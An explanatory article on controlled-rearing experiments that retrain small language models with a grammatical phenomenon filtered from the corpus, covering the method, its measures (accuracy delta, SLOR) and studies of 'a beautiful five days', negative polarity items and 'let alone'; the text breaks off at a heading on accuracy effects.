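# Controlled-rearing experiments that retrain language models with a target phenomenon removed from the corpus

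## What a controlled-rearing experiment on a language model is

English speakers accept the phrase "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "five beautiful days" is a much more common order. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied how a language model learns to accept such phrases. They trained a model on about 100 million words of English after deleting every sentence they could find that contained one, and checked whether it gave these phrases a higher probability than corrupted versions like "a five beautiful days". It did so less often than a model trained on the complete text, but far more often than chance.

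In a controlled-rearing experiment, the experimenter trains a language model from the start on chosen text to see what that text contributes to the finished model. In the removal design, the experimenter filters one target out of an ordinary body of text, such as a grammatical construction, a kind of fact or the text behind some capability. The experimenter then trains two otherwise identical models, a filtered model on what remains and a full-corpus model on text that still includes the target. If the filtered model has the ability anyway, it may have learned it from related text, or the filter may have missed some of the target.

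### Where the name comes from

In the original experiments, biologists raised young animals in controlled surroundings and then tested what the animals could perceive. One variety is stripe rearing, in which an animal grows up seeing mainly lines of a single orientation. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* describes how researchers do this with special lenses or a chamber with striped walls. Blakemore and Cooper raised cats in a striped environment and found that the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded mostly to lines near the orientation the cats had seen. Other early results conflicted with theirs. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* reports that Stryker and colleagues later found many cells that had become unselective or unresponsive. That pattern also fits a different explanation, in which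 experience does not retune cells, and cells tuned from birth to the missing orientation only respond less.

Chicks suit the method well. They can walk on their first day and need no parent, so an experimenter can control everything a chick sees from the onset of vision, as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains. Chicks raised with a single object in view still come to perceive shape. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, ran the same experiment on artificial neural networks. They built a virtual copy of the rearing chamber, recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated animal moving through it, and trained networks that had no built-in knowledge of objects or shapes. The networks also came to group new objects by shape, but failed to when the team restricted the variety of views.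 The chicks' success is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed for an inborn ability to perceive shape, since a learner without one reached the same result from simulated versions of the same views.

*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) compares changing a language model's training text to changing what a newborn chick sees. Later authors credit the idea to Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University. In *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, Frank (2023) proposed using language models as a model system for studying how language and reasoning emerge, so that researchers could experiment on them in place of the human mind. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, defined controlled rearing as "manipulating data while holding the model constant". They noted that cognitive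 scientists had worked this way long before, citing a 1999 paper by Christiansen and Chater. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) gave the method a second name, filtered corpus training, in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) treats the two names as labels for one line of research.

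Controlled rearing of language models resembles an older method from connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models the mind with artificial neural networks. Connectionists borrowed the lesion experiment from neurology: they train a network, delete some of its units or connections, and record which abilities suffer. This shows which parts of the trained network an ability depends on, but not what the network learned the ability from, because the deletion happens after training. Controlled rearing keeps the network whole, changes its training data and trains it again, which requires a full training run for each new question.

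### The argument that the first studies addressed

Much of the early work addressed an old dispute in linguistics about the poverty of the stimulus. People confidently judge some sentences to be acceptable or unacceptable even though they have rarely or never heard sentences of that kind, so their experience seems too limited to have taught them the rules behind these judgments. Noam Chomsky and linguists who follow him conclude that people are born with part of their knowledge of grammar.

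Training on a filtered corpus tests the middle step of this argument. If a learner without built-in grammar masters a construction from a human-sized amount of text that never contains it, then the remaining text was rich enough, at least for that learner. The earlier studies that Patil and colleagues list include one by Warstadt from 2022 on subject-auxiliary inversion, the rule that turns "the dog is barking" into "is the dog barking?".

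Researchers disagree about how much such a result shows about people. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Warstadt and Bowman hold that a model's success on input at least as limited as a human learner's is evidence that the model is a good proxy for human linguistic knowledge. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, write that findings on language models do not carry over directly to humans, and that the experiments test whether a proposed explanation is viable for a general statistical learner. The second position seems safer, because an experiment on a model can show that a rule is learnable from certain text without showing that children learn it from the same text in the same way.

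Many of the experiments use small corpora because the size of the input matters for this dispute. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough upper bounds of 60 million words for what a five-year-old has heard and about 400 million for what a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read. GPT-3 (2020) trained on some 500 billion tokens. The BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on 10 million or 100 million words, supplies text on the human scale, and Misra and Mahowald took their corpus from it. The challenge holds the data fixed and invites entrants to vary the learner, which is the reverse of controlled rearing.

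### Training and testing terms

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, given the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers that start at random values. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a program goes through a large body of text, the corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. Wang and colleagues trained models with 115 million parameters, and Patil and colleagues trained models with about 67 million. Current commercial models are several orders of magnitude larger.

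A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the training text. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models, so some of the difference between any two models is due to chance.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Perplexity is too coarse for most controlled-rearing questions, because one rare construction hardly affects an average over a whole test corpus. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and of which only one is acceptable. Patil and colleagues give the example "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model passes if it assigns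 the higher probability to the first.

The same pair illustrates two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence is training text that contains the target itself, here a sentence whose subject has a prepositional phrase attached to it ("of lights"). Indirect evidence is text that lacks the target but is informative about it. A model can learn from "the sketch doesn't appear" that verbs agree with their subjects, and from "she bought a sketch of lights" that "sketch" is the main noun of such a phrase. Together, these two facts are in principle enough to choose the correct sentence in the pair. Text can also provide indirect evidence that a form is not allowed, which linguists call indirect negative evidence. For example, a learner who keeps meeting "she made him laugh" where "she laughed him" would have been shorter has some reason to conclude that speakers avoid the shorter form.

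### The protocol

The experimenter first chooses a target and forms a hypothesis about what else in the corpus might teach the same thing. Misra and Mahowald consider the hypothesis the harder part. For the phrase they studied, one candidate was the treatment of a plural measure as a single unit, as in "five miles is a long way to go". The target can be a whole construction or only its use with certain words. Patil and colleagues removed every subject with a prepositional phrase attached, but for the passive they removed only the passive uses of verbs that appeared in their test, so the model was still trained on other verbs in the passive.

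The next step is to build a detector, a program that finds the target in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald wrote a search pattern for text in which software had labelled each word's part of speech. Patil and colleagues searched automatic analyses of sentence structure. Wang and colleagues used the grammatical annotations in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers.

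No detector is perfect, so the experiment's value depends on filter recall, the share of true instances that the detector finds. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the instances that the detector missed. To look for missed instances, Misra and Mahowald ran a second, very permissive search for any "a" or "an" that came before a numeral and a plural noun. They sorted the results by hand and refined the main pattern until it caught 17 of the 18 true cases in the last batch. Patil and colleagues preferred filters that err on the side of removing too much, one of which removed 18.5 per cent of all sentences.

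Experimenters usually remove the entire sentence that contains the target. This makes the filtered corpus smaller than the original, and a model trained on it might do worse for that reason alone, so they equalise the sizes of the corpora. Misra and Mahowald repeated some of the remaining sentences until the model saw as many tokens as in the original corpus. Patil and colleagues instead cut every corpus, including the full one, to 2.4 million lines. Their token counts still differed by as much as 4.2 per cent, because some filters removed long sentences more often than short ones.

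The experimenter then trains each model with several random seeds, using the same architecture and training settings. Misra and Mahowald averaged over three seeds, and Wang and colleagues averaged over five. Broader studies can require many more runs. Patil and colleagues needed 160 to train five seeds for each combination of 16 corpora and two architectures.

The comparison is informative only if the full-corpus model has the ability in question. Wang and colleagues checked this in a separate step. They were studying what stops a model from accepting sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary", so they first confirmed that the full-corpus model gave such sentences less probability than "Tommy made Mary laugh". They also ran the comparison on verbs such as "hit", where the preference should reverse, to rule out a general preference for sentences with "made".

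The test items must be absent from both corpora, because otherwise the full-corpus model might succeed by having memorised them. Misra and Mahowald discarded four test phrases that occurred in their corpus, and Wang and colleagues wrote test items that did not occur in CHILDES.

A further control is matched random removal, in which the experimenter removes the same amount of comparable but untargeted text and trains another model on the result. This is necessary even after equalising, because repeating sentences to fill a gap restores the amount of text but not its variety. Misra and Mahowald removed as many tokens as in their largest targeted removal, but left all the suspected phenomena in place. Wang and colleagues matched more closely. To test the importance of the 99 sentences in CHILDES of the type "made me laugh", they removed those sentences from one corpus and 99 other uses of "laugh"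 from another, so that the verb was equally frequent in both and only the construction differed.

### The measures

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test items on which the model prefers the acceptable version. Patil and colleagues turned it into a comparison between models, the accuracy delta:

accuracy delta = accuracy of the filtered model − accuracy of the full-corpus model

Both accuracies are measured on the same test, and the full-corpus figure is an average over seeds. A negative delta means that filtering lowered accuracy. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent for a single minimal pair but 6.25 per cent in Misra and Mahowald's test, which counts an item as correct only if the model scores the acceptable phrase above all four corrupted versions.

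Accuracy records only which sentence wins. To see by how much, Patil and colleagues subtracted the logarithms of the two probabilities:

log-probability difference = log P(acceptable sentence) − log P(unacceptable sentence)

A positive value is a correct choice, and its size shows how strong the preference is. A sentence's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are negative, so long sentences and sentences with rare words score low regardless of their grammar. This effect largely cancels out within a minimal pair, but not when an experimenter compares one phrase across two models, because removing text from a corpus also changes how often individual words occur in it.

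For this reason Misra and Mahowald used the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = [log P(phrase, given the words before it) − log P(phrase from word frequencies alone)] ÷ number of tokens in the phrase

The first term comes from the language model. The second comes from a unigram model, which uses only token frequencies. The experimenter estimates the unigram model separately for each corpus. The subtraction leaves the contribution of context and word order, and the division corrects for length.

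Wang and colleagues used the mean negative log-likelihood, which is the model's average surprise per token:

mean negative log-likelihood = −(1 ÷ n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + … + log P(token n, given all earlier tokens)]

A higher value means a less expected sentence. Raising the number *e* to this power gives the perplexity of the sentence.

All the figures in this example, including those below, are invented. On a test of 200 minimal pairs, the full-corpus model gets 180 right, or 90 per cent, and the filtered model gets 164, or 82 per cent, so the accuracy delta is −8 percentage points. A third model, trained after a matched random removal, gets 178 right, for a delta of −1. Removing the target text in particular then accounts for about seven of the eight points, provided that different seeds of the same model vary by much less than that. One pair contrasts "a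 happy six weeks" with "a six happy weeks". Each phrase has four tokens, and the logarithms are natural.

| | Full-corpus model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of "a happy six weeks" | −20.0 | −24.0 |
| Log probability of "a six happy weeks" | −26.0 | −26.4 |
| Log-probability difference | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Log probability of the four words from frequency alone | −30.0 | −30.4 |
| SLOR of "a happy six weeks" | 2.5 | 1.6 |
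| SLOR of "a six happy weeks" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood of "a happy six weeks" | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood of "a six happy weeks" | 6.5 | 6.6 |

Both models choose correctly, so this pair adds nothing to the accuracy delta, but the filtered model's preference is much weaker. The full-corpus model assigns the correct order about 400 times the probability of the wrong one (*e* to the power of 6.0), while the filtered model assigns it only 11 times the probability (*e* to the power of 2.4). A model's preference for the correct order can therefore weaken a lot with little or no change in accuracy.

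The SLOR rows separate the decline caused by rarer words from the rest of the decline. The correct phrase's log probability per token fell by 1.0, from −5.0 to −6.0, but its SLOR fell by only 0.9. The other 0.1 came from deleting sentences that contained words like "weeks", which made those words slightly rarer in the corpus. This effect accounts for the wrong order's entire decline in log probability, so its SLOR stays at 1.0.

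In the table, the gap between the two orders shrank from 6.0 to 2.4 because the correct order lost probability, which is unsurprising when the removed sentences were examples of it. The wrong order also became slightly less expected, with its mean negative log-likelihood rising from 6.5 to 6.6, so the smaller gap does not show that the filtered model tolerates it more. An experiment on what teaches a model to avoid a form therefore has to measure the probability of that form by itself. Wang and colleagues describe this problem and warn that earlier work using the difference measure may have seen an effect that was not there.

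### What a drop means, and what no drop means

If the filtered model does worse than the full-corpus model, by more than the variation between seeds and by more than the matched random removal explains, then the removed text mattered, given everything else in the corpus. Whether a model needs some text depends on what other text it can learn from, and a corpus a thousand times larger may contain so much indirect evidence that the same removal has no effect. The result is also specific to the learner and training procedure used in the experiment.

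If the score does not drop, the removed text was not needed, but the original model may still have used it. For example, a corpus might contain two sets of sentences, A and B, either of which is enough to teach a rule. A model trained on the full corpus might learn the rule mostly from A, while a model trained without A would learn it from B and score just as well. Removing only B would not lower the score either. Someone who ran only these two experiments might conclude that neither set helped teach the rule, although removing both would prevent the model from learning it. The score may also stay the same because the filter left part of the target in the corpus.

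The practical solution is to remove the candidate sources of evidence together as well as singly. Misra and Mahowald did so when they deleted the sentences that treat plural measures as singular. This deletion had a limited effect on the model's scores on new phrases like "a beautiful five days" when phrases of that type remained in the corpus, but lowered the scores much more when those phrases were also removed. The model relied far more on the related sentences when it had no direct examples, so an experiment that removed only the related sentences would have underestimated what a model can learn from them.

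## Removing one rare construction

Linguists call phrases like "a beautiful five days" the article-adjective-numeral-noun construction, or AANN. Misra and Mahowald detected 2,448 AANN phrases among the 11.5 million utterances of the BabyLM corpus, or about one in every 4,700 utterances, so deleting them hardly changes the rest of the corpus.

### Accuracy with and without the construction

The test sentences came from Mahowald's earlier *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments* (2023), which compared human ratings of AANN phrases with GPT-3's. People did not rate the construction significantly lower than the ordinary order ("five beautiful days"), and they rated four kinds of corrupted phrase about equally bad. Misra and Mahowald kept 2,027 sentences that people had rated above 7 out of 10. The four corruptions of "a beautiful five days" are "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days",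 "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passes only if the intact phrase has the highest SLOR of the five.

Misra and Mahowald's (2024) full-corpus models passed about 70 per cent of the items, and their filtered models passed 47 per cent. GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama-2-7B (2023), which were trained on far more text, passed 78 and 83 per cent respectively. Misra and Mahowald also tested 2-gram and 4-gram models, which use counts from the corpus to predict each word from only the previous one or three words. Both scored 0 per cent, so counts of short word sequences are not enough to pass the test.

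Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, which is one half to the fourth power. That would be correct if the four comparisons were independent, but the intact phrase takes part in all of them, so a phrase that happens to score high will tend to win all four. If a model's five scores were exchangeable, meaning that each version was equally likely to score highest, the intact phrase would win all four comparisons one time in five. Chance is then 20 per cent, and the filtered models still exceed it, but by about 27 points rather than 41. Models without the relevant knowledge need not score 20 per cent either. The n-gram models scored 0 because, on every item, at least one corruption scored higher than the intact phrase.

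A comparison with artificial constructions avoids the question of chance. Misra and Mahowald replaced the AANN phrases in the corpus with one of two scrambled versions that break English grammar, "a five beautiful days" or "five beautiful a days", and trained new models on the result. They then built a matching test for each version, with the scrambled phrase as the correct answer and four corruptions of it as the wrong ones. The 47 per cent scored on the real construction without examples would mean little if models could do as well on any word order after seeing about 2,400 examples. Models trained on the "five beautiful a days" order scored only 37 per cent on it, and about 43 per cent on real AANN phrases, which their corpus did not contain.

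The scrambled test is harder than the AANN test. Removing the article from "a beautiful five days" leaves "beautiful five days", which is bad English, but removing it from either scramble leaves "five beautiful days", which is good English and very common. To pass the scrambled test, a model must therefore score a newly invented word order higher than an ordinary phrase, which it never has to do in the AANN test. This difference in difficulty probably explains some of the gap between 47 and 37 per cent. The scrambles still support the weaker conclusion that a few thousand examples do not teach a model just any word order, so the rest of the corpus must help it learn the real one.

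### Whether missed phrases could explain the result

The filtered models may still have had direct evidence from AANN phrases that the detector missed. Misra and Mahowald checked their search patterns against successive batches sorted by hand. The first pattern found 29 of the 49 true cases in its batch, the second found 18 of 24, and the final one found 17 of 18.

A batch of 18 is too small to pin down filter recall. The exact 95 per cent interval for 17 successes in 18 runs from 72.7 to 99.9 per cent. Its lower end is the recall *r* at which a batch at least this good would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time:

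18 × *r*¹⁷ × (1 − *r*) + *r*¹⁸ = 0.025

If all 2,448 detections are genuine, the number of missed phrases is 2,448 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, where *r* is recall. That is 144 at the observed recall of 94.4 per cent, and from about 3 to about 920 across the whole interval for recall.

To account for missed phrases, Misra and Mahowald ran what they call a pollution control, which assumed that the detector had missed 300 phrases. They described this number as conservatively high. It corresponds to a recall of 89.1 per cent, and a detector with that recall would find at least 17 of 18 cases about 40 per cent of the time. The number is twice the best estimate of missed phrases but only a third of the maximum consistent with the interval. The single missed case contained a typing error ("pound" for "pounds") and arguably should not count. Leaving it out gives 17 out of 17, a lower limit of 80.5 per cent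 and up to about 590 missed phrases, which is still more than 300. The interval also covers only phrases that the permissive search could find.

The control replaced 300 of the AANN phrases in the full corpus with phrases in one of the scrambled orders. If 300 examples were enough to teach a construction, accuracy on that order should have risen and accuracy on AANN phrases should have fallen. Misra and Mahowald found almost no change in either, and concluded that AANN phrases missed during removal did not explain their result.

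The 300 scrambled phrases only weakly imitate AANN phrases that the filter missed. The other 2,148 AANN phrases stayed in the corpus, where they outnumbered the scrambled ones seven to one and favoured a competing word order. A missed AANN phrase has no such competition in the filtered corpus, and it has support from related text such as "a few days", whereas a scrambled phrase has little. So 300 missed phrases could have a larger effect than 300 scrambled ones.

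AANN phrases that the detector misses may help the filtered models, judging from the study's two versions. In the March 2024 version, Misra and Mahowald detected and removed 2,301 phrases, and the filtered models scored 54 per cent. In the version last revised in June 2025, the detector found 147 more phrases, and the filtered models scored 47 per cent. The models trained on "five beautiful a days" also did worse on real AANN phrases, scoring 43 per cent instead of 54, while the full-corpus models scored about 70 per cent both times. This does not prove that the missed phrases helped, because other details may have changed between the versions and each figure averages only three seeds.

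A more direct control would put known numbers of real AANN phrases, such as 150, 300 and 900, back into the filtered corpus and measure how accuracy rises. Until someone does this, 47 per cent is best read as an upper estimate of these models' accuracy without direct evidence of the construction.

### Which related text the models used

Misra and Mahowald's second experiment depends less on the detector finding every AANN phrase. They removed AANN phrases along with one kind of related text at a time, then compared the resulting models with models whose training text lacked only the AANN phrases. They used the same detector each time, so any phrases it missed were mostly the same in both sets of training text.

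They tested four ideas about what models might learn the construction from. The table's last column gives each one's effect on the SLOR of intact AANN phrases, compared with removing only AANN phrases.

| Text removed along with AANN phrases | Example | Instances removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word order after any determiner | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
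| Plural nouns after "a few", "a couple", "a dozen" | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| The row above, plus plural measures with singular verbs | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Adjectives after "a" or "an", until they are no more common there than numerals | "a beautiful" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random text containing none of the above | – | As many tokens as in the row above | Smaller than any large drop |

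Removing the phrases most similar to the target made almost no difference. "The beautiful five days" has the same order of adjective, number and noun, but "the" goes with plural nouns anyway, so such phrases give no evidence that "a" can too. "A few days" does provide that evidence, and "five miles is a long way" shows a plural measure behaving as a single unit. When Misra and Mahowald removed both of these types along with the AANN phrases, unseen AANN phrases became 36.5 per cent less likely on average. The "a few days" type makes up about 88 per cent of the combined set, so the experiment is better evidence about that pattern than about singular verbs.

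Removing text at random took out far more text than removing measure phrases but caused less damage, so the loss of text alone cannot explain the damage from removing measure phrases. This result does not show that "the beautiful five days" is useless to a model, since other text may teach the same word order.

The effect of balancing adjectives and numerals may have a simpler explanation. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numerals do in BabyLM, so any model could prefer "a beautiful five" to "a five beautiful" without any grasp of the construction. Misra and Mahowald repeated the removals with 4-gram models. Balancing the frequencies strongly affected these models, while the other removals made hardly any difference. A preference based on neighbouring words can therefore explain the frequency effect, but not the effect of removing phrases like "a few days".

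These figures measure only the SLOR of the intact phrase, which can fall and still be higher than that of the corrupted versions. The first version of the study also reported 40 per cent accuracy after removing both AANN phrases and measure phrases, compared with 54 per cent after removing AANN phrases alone, so losing the related text did lead to more wrong choices.

The design can test only the sources of evidence that the experimenter thinks of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raise this limitation. They first estimate mathematically how much each training sentence affects a model's grammatical preferences, then retrain without the most influential sentences that do not contain the target. Across 15 grammatical phenomena, this lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than removing matched random sentences.

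Direct examples do not always help as much as they did with AANN phrases. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct examples had no consistent effect for the phenomena it covered. For rare forms such as "wanna", it suggests that the share of relevant examples in the corpus may matter more than the total amount of related text. Removing common sentences raises that share and could in principle help the model. Misra and Mahowald saw the opposite effect when they removed "a few days".

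### Variety among the examples

In their third experiment, Misra and Mahowald kept half of the AANN phrases and varied which half. They sorted the 2,448 phrases by how often the words in their open slots (adjective, numeral and noun) recurred, and split them into two sets of 1,224. The repetitive set included "great many things" 42 times and "good many years" 21 times. The varied set consisted of phrases like "massive 108 years" and "impressive 30 appearances", which occurred once each. They also made a separate split for each slot.

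Models trained with the varied set gave unseen AANN phrases a higher SLOR than models trained with the repetitive set. The same was true when only the adjectives or only the nouns varied, but variety in the numerals made little difference. Misra and Mahowald suggest that numerals may already be more interchangeable than other words. All of these models scored between those trained with every AANN phrase and those trained with none.

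The result fits research showing that people extend a pattern to new words more readily after meeting it with many different ones. But the varied set may have helped partly because its phrases were more like the test phrases, few of which resemble near-idioms such as "a great many things." Separating the two explanations would require varying the number of different words while keeping the phrases equally similar to the test phrases.

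### An earlier experiment on "any" and "ever"

Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) had removed evidence in a similar way three years earlier in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, where they already called the method filtered corpus training. They targeted negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. For example, "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is fine, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not.

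A common explanation of the restriction is based on meaning. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", so replacing the general term with a more specific one keeps the sentence true. Linguists call such an environment downward monotone. Without the negation, the inference runs from specific to general, since "Mary ate chocolate cookies" implies "Mary ate cookies" but not the reverse. That environment is upward monotone. To a good approximation, negative polarity items are acceptable in downward monotone environments, which include negation, "rarely", "only" and clauses with "if".

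Jumelet and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model groups these environments together or just memorises that "any" often follows "not". They trained recurrent networks with 71 million parameters on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The later studies used transformers, a newer design.

One experiment deleted every sentence containing any of 40 negative polarity items. A diagnostic classifier, a simple program that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, was then trained to tell the two kinds of environment apart. It was correct 97 per cent of the time with the full-corpus models and 95 per cent with the filtered ones. The filtered models therefore contained information about the distinction, even though their training text lacked the words that depend on it. However, the classifier was given labelled examples of both kinds, so its success does not show that the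 models would have used this information.

In another experiment, Jumelet and colleagues made nine corpora, each without the sentences in which a negative polarity item, such as "any" or "ever", followed one particular kind of trigger. For adverbs, they removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept "Mary rarely ate cookies" and sentences with "any" or "ever" after other triggers. They tested whether a model gave the item a higher probability in an acceptable context than in a minimally different unacceptable one, so chance was 50 per cent.

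| Environment from which items were removed | Typical trigger | Full-corpus accuracy (%) | Filtered accuracy (%) | Accuracy delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | "rarely" | 88 | 81 | −7 |
| Conditionals | "if" | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| Negative determiners | "no" | 93 | 89 | −4 |
| Sentence negation | "not" | 82 | 69 | −13 |
| "Only" | "only" | 84 | 74 | −10 |
| Quantifiers | "every" | 79 | 69 | −10 |
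| Embedded questions | "whether" | 85 | 83 | −2 |
| Simple questions | "did" at the start | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| Superlatives | "oldest" | 76 | 72 | −4 |

Every filtered model scored above chance, so the models extended the restriction to environments where their training data contained no negative polarity items. Jumelet and colleagues call the drops slight, which is fair for some of them but not all. On conditionals, the full-corpus models beat chance by 30 points, and the filtered models by only half as much.

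The models' inner workings changed more than their accuracy. Jumelet and colleagues compared the classifier's pattern with the pattern the model used to predict each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, and ranked the words by similarity. For sentence negation, negative polarity items had a median rank of 28 in the full-corpus models and 1,152 in the models trained without them after "not". The lower ranking was still far above the chance level of about 25,000, but the link between sentence negation and these words had clearly weakened.

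The removal was milder than Misra and Mahowald's later one. The filtered models were still trained on many examples of "ever" and only had to extend its use to one more environment. Jumelet and colleagues also left open whether the models tracked which inferences are valid or relied on some other property that the environments share.

### Form without meaning in "let alone"

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, tested form and meaning separately. They used the same corpus and model design as Misra and Mahowald but chose an even rarer construction, *let alone* (as in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid"), which occurs fewer than 300 times in BabyLM.

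"Let alone" resembles "and" but has restrictions of its own. It normally needs a negation, it cannot join two complete clauses ("I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone I couldn't lift the red crate"), and it does not fit into sentences that begin "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that ...". Scivetti and colleagues tested each restriction by changing a sentence to violate it and measuring how much the sentence's SLOR fell. The model passed if SLOR fell more with "let alone" than with "and". To cancel out preferences for particular colours, they ran each item with the colours in both orders and required a pass on both.

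The test of meaning compared two continuations of sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses". One continuation said that the black pair cost more, and the other said that the red pair did. Only the first fits, because "let alone" places the second item higher on a scale, in this case price. If "and" replaces "let alone", neither continuation fits better.

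The table shows average percentage accuracy over two seeds. The shortened-clause column is a control, because "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate" is acceptable. A model that has learned this should score near the stated chance level of 25 per cent.

| Text removed | Needs negation | Cannot join full clauses | Cannot follow "It is" | Shortened clause (control) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
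| None | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 37.5 | 4.9 |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 58.1 | 9.3 |
| The same, plus "more than" and "less than" | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 42.4 | 11.2 |
| Every "let" | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Every "alone" | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Every "let" and every "alone" | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 6.4 |

Removing "let alone" and its closest relatives left the scores on form high, much as Misra and Mahowald's work would predict. But the score on joining full clauses rose, and the score on the control rose from 37.5 to 58.1 per cent. The filtered models had begun to penalise an acceptable use of "let alone" too, so part of their success on the forbidden uses may reflect a broader penalty on unusual sentences with "let alone".

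The scores on two of the three restrictions collapsed when Scivetti and colleagues removed every "let" or every "alone". They conclude that the models combined what they had learned about the two words elsewhere. But a model could reject the joined clauses without representing "let alone" as a unit, because "let" usually takes an object, which makes "the red crate" a more likely continuation than "I couldn't". Models trained without either word still passed the negation test 62.9 per cent of the time, possibly because "and" is itself somewhat less natural after a negation, where English often uses "or". The study had no matched random removal. Its 12 training runs cover only the six corpora in the table, with two seeds each.

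On meaning, even the full-corpus models scored 4.9 per cent, far below the stated chance level of 25 per cent. That chance level treats the two colour orders as independent coin tosses. A model that ignored which colour came first would favour the same continuation in both orders, pass one and fail the other, and score close to 0. The result is therefore what one would expect if the models made almost no use of the order, and it need not mean that they understood the construction backwards. Scivetti and colleagues also report that the models' preferences between the continuations were very close to zero.

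When Scivetti and colleagues posed the task as a question, GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, chose the correct continuation 94 per cent of the time. The items are therefore solvable, although the change of format makes this score hard to compare directly with the smaller models' scores. The filtered models' scores on meaning cannot be used to infer which text teaches it, because the models trained on the full corpus had not learned it either.

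Learning a construction's form is different from learning its meaning, which limits what "learned" can mean in all three studies. Misra and Mahowald's models trained without AANN phrases learned to give those phrases more probability than certain corrupted versions. They did not test whether the models could interpret the phrases, for example by treating the five days as a single stretch of time. Their closest evidence is about adjective choice. People prefer "mere" or "hefty" to "beautiful" in these phrases and reject "a blue five pencils", and the models showed a similar pattern with or without AANN phrases in training. This pattern may reflect sensitivity to meaning, but a model could also learn it from the words that usually accompany numbers and measures.

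This narrow sense of "learned" covers much of the dispute over the poverty of the stimulus, which depends on judgments of acceptability. The theories known as construction grammar require more, because they define a construction as a pairing of form and meaning and hold that people learn the two together. By that standard, Scivetti and colleagues' models had learned how "let alone" behaves in a sentence but not the construction itself.

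## Removing many grammatical phenomena with one protocol

A single construction may not be typical of grammar in general. The studies of "a beautiful five days", "any" and "let alone" also used different tests and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. In 2024, Patil and colleagues applied one protocol to 15 grammatical phenomena. They wrote a filter for each phenomenon and applied it to an 83-million-token corpus of English Wikipedia. Their tests came from BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, and 31 of these sets each match a filter.

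They also compared two architectures of nearly equal size, an LSTM and a transformer. The LSTM, the older design, processes a text one token at a time and keeps a compressed summary of the earlier tokens, while the transformer can use every earlier token directly. Each accuracy figure is an average over five seeds.

### A filter for a structure and a filter for words

Twelve of the filters each remove a sentence structure. One targets subjects that contain a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The plural "lights" is next to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly predict "don't".

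The filter works on a dependency parse, an automatic analysis that links each word to the word it belongs to. It removes any sentence in which a verb has a noun as its subject, a second noun is attached to that subject, and a preposition is attached to the second noun. It would remove "The height of the tower surprised visitors" but keep "Visitors admired the height of the tower", where "of the tower" belongs to the object. As a check, Patil and colleagues ran the filter on the test sentences, and it caught 99.5 per cent of them. Recall on the corpus may be lower, because Wikipedia's sentences are longer and less regular.

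The other three filters remove sentences that use particular words in a structure, but keep sentences that use other words in it. One covers ordinary subject-verb agreement, with test pairs such as "The woman cleans every public park" and "The women cleans every public park". It deletes every sentence in which a noun from the tests is the subject, which is 11.3 per cent of the corpus. The remaining text still contains "woman" as an object and other nouns as subjects. To pass the test, the model has to learn from phrases like "a woman" that the word is singular, learn from other nouns that singular subjects go with "cleans", and combine the two.

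### The effect on accuracy

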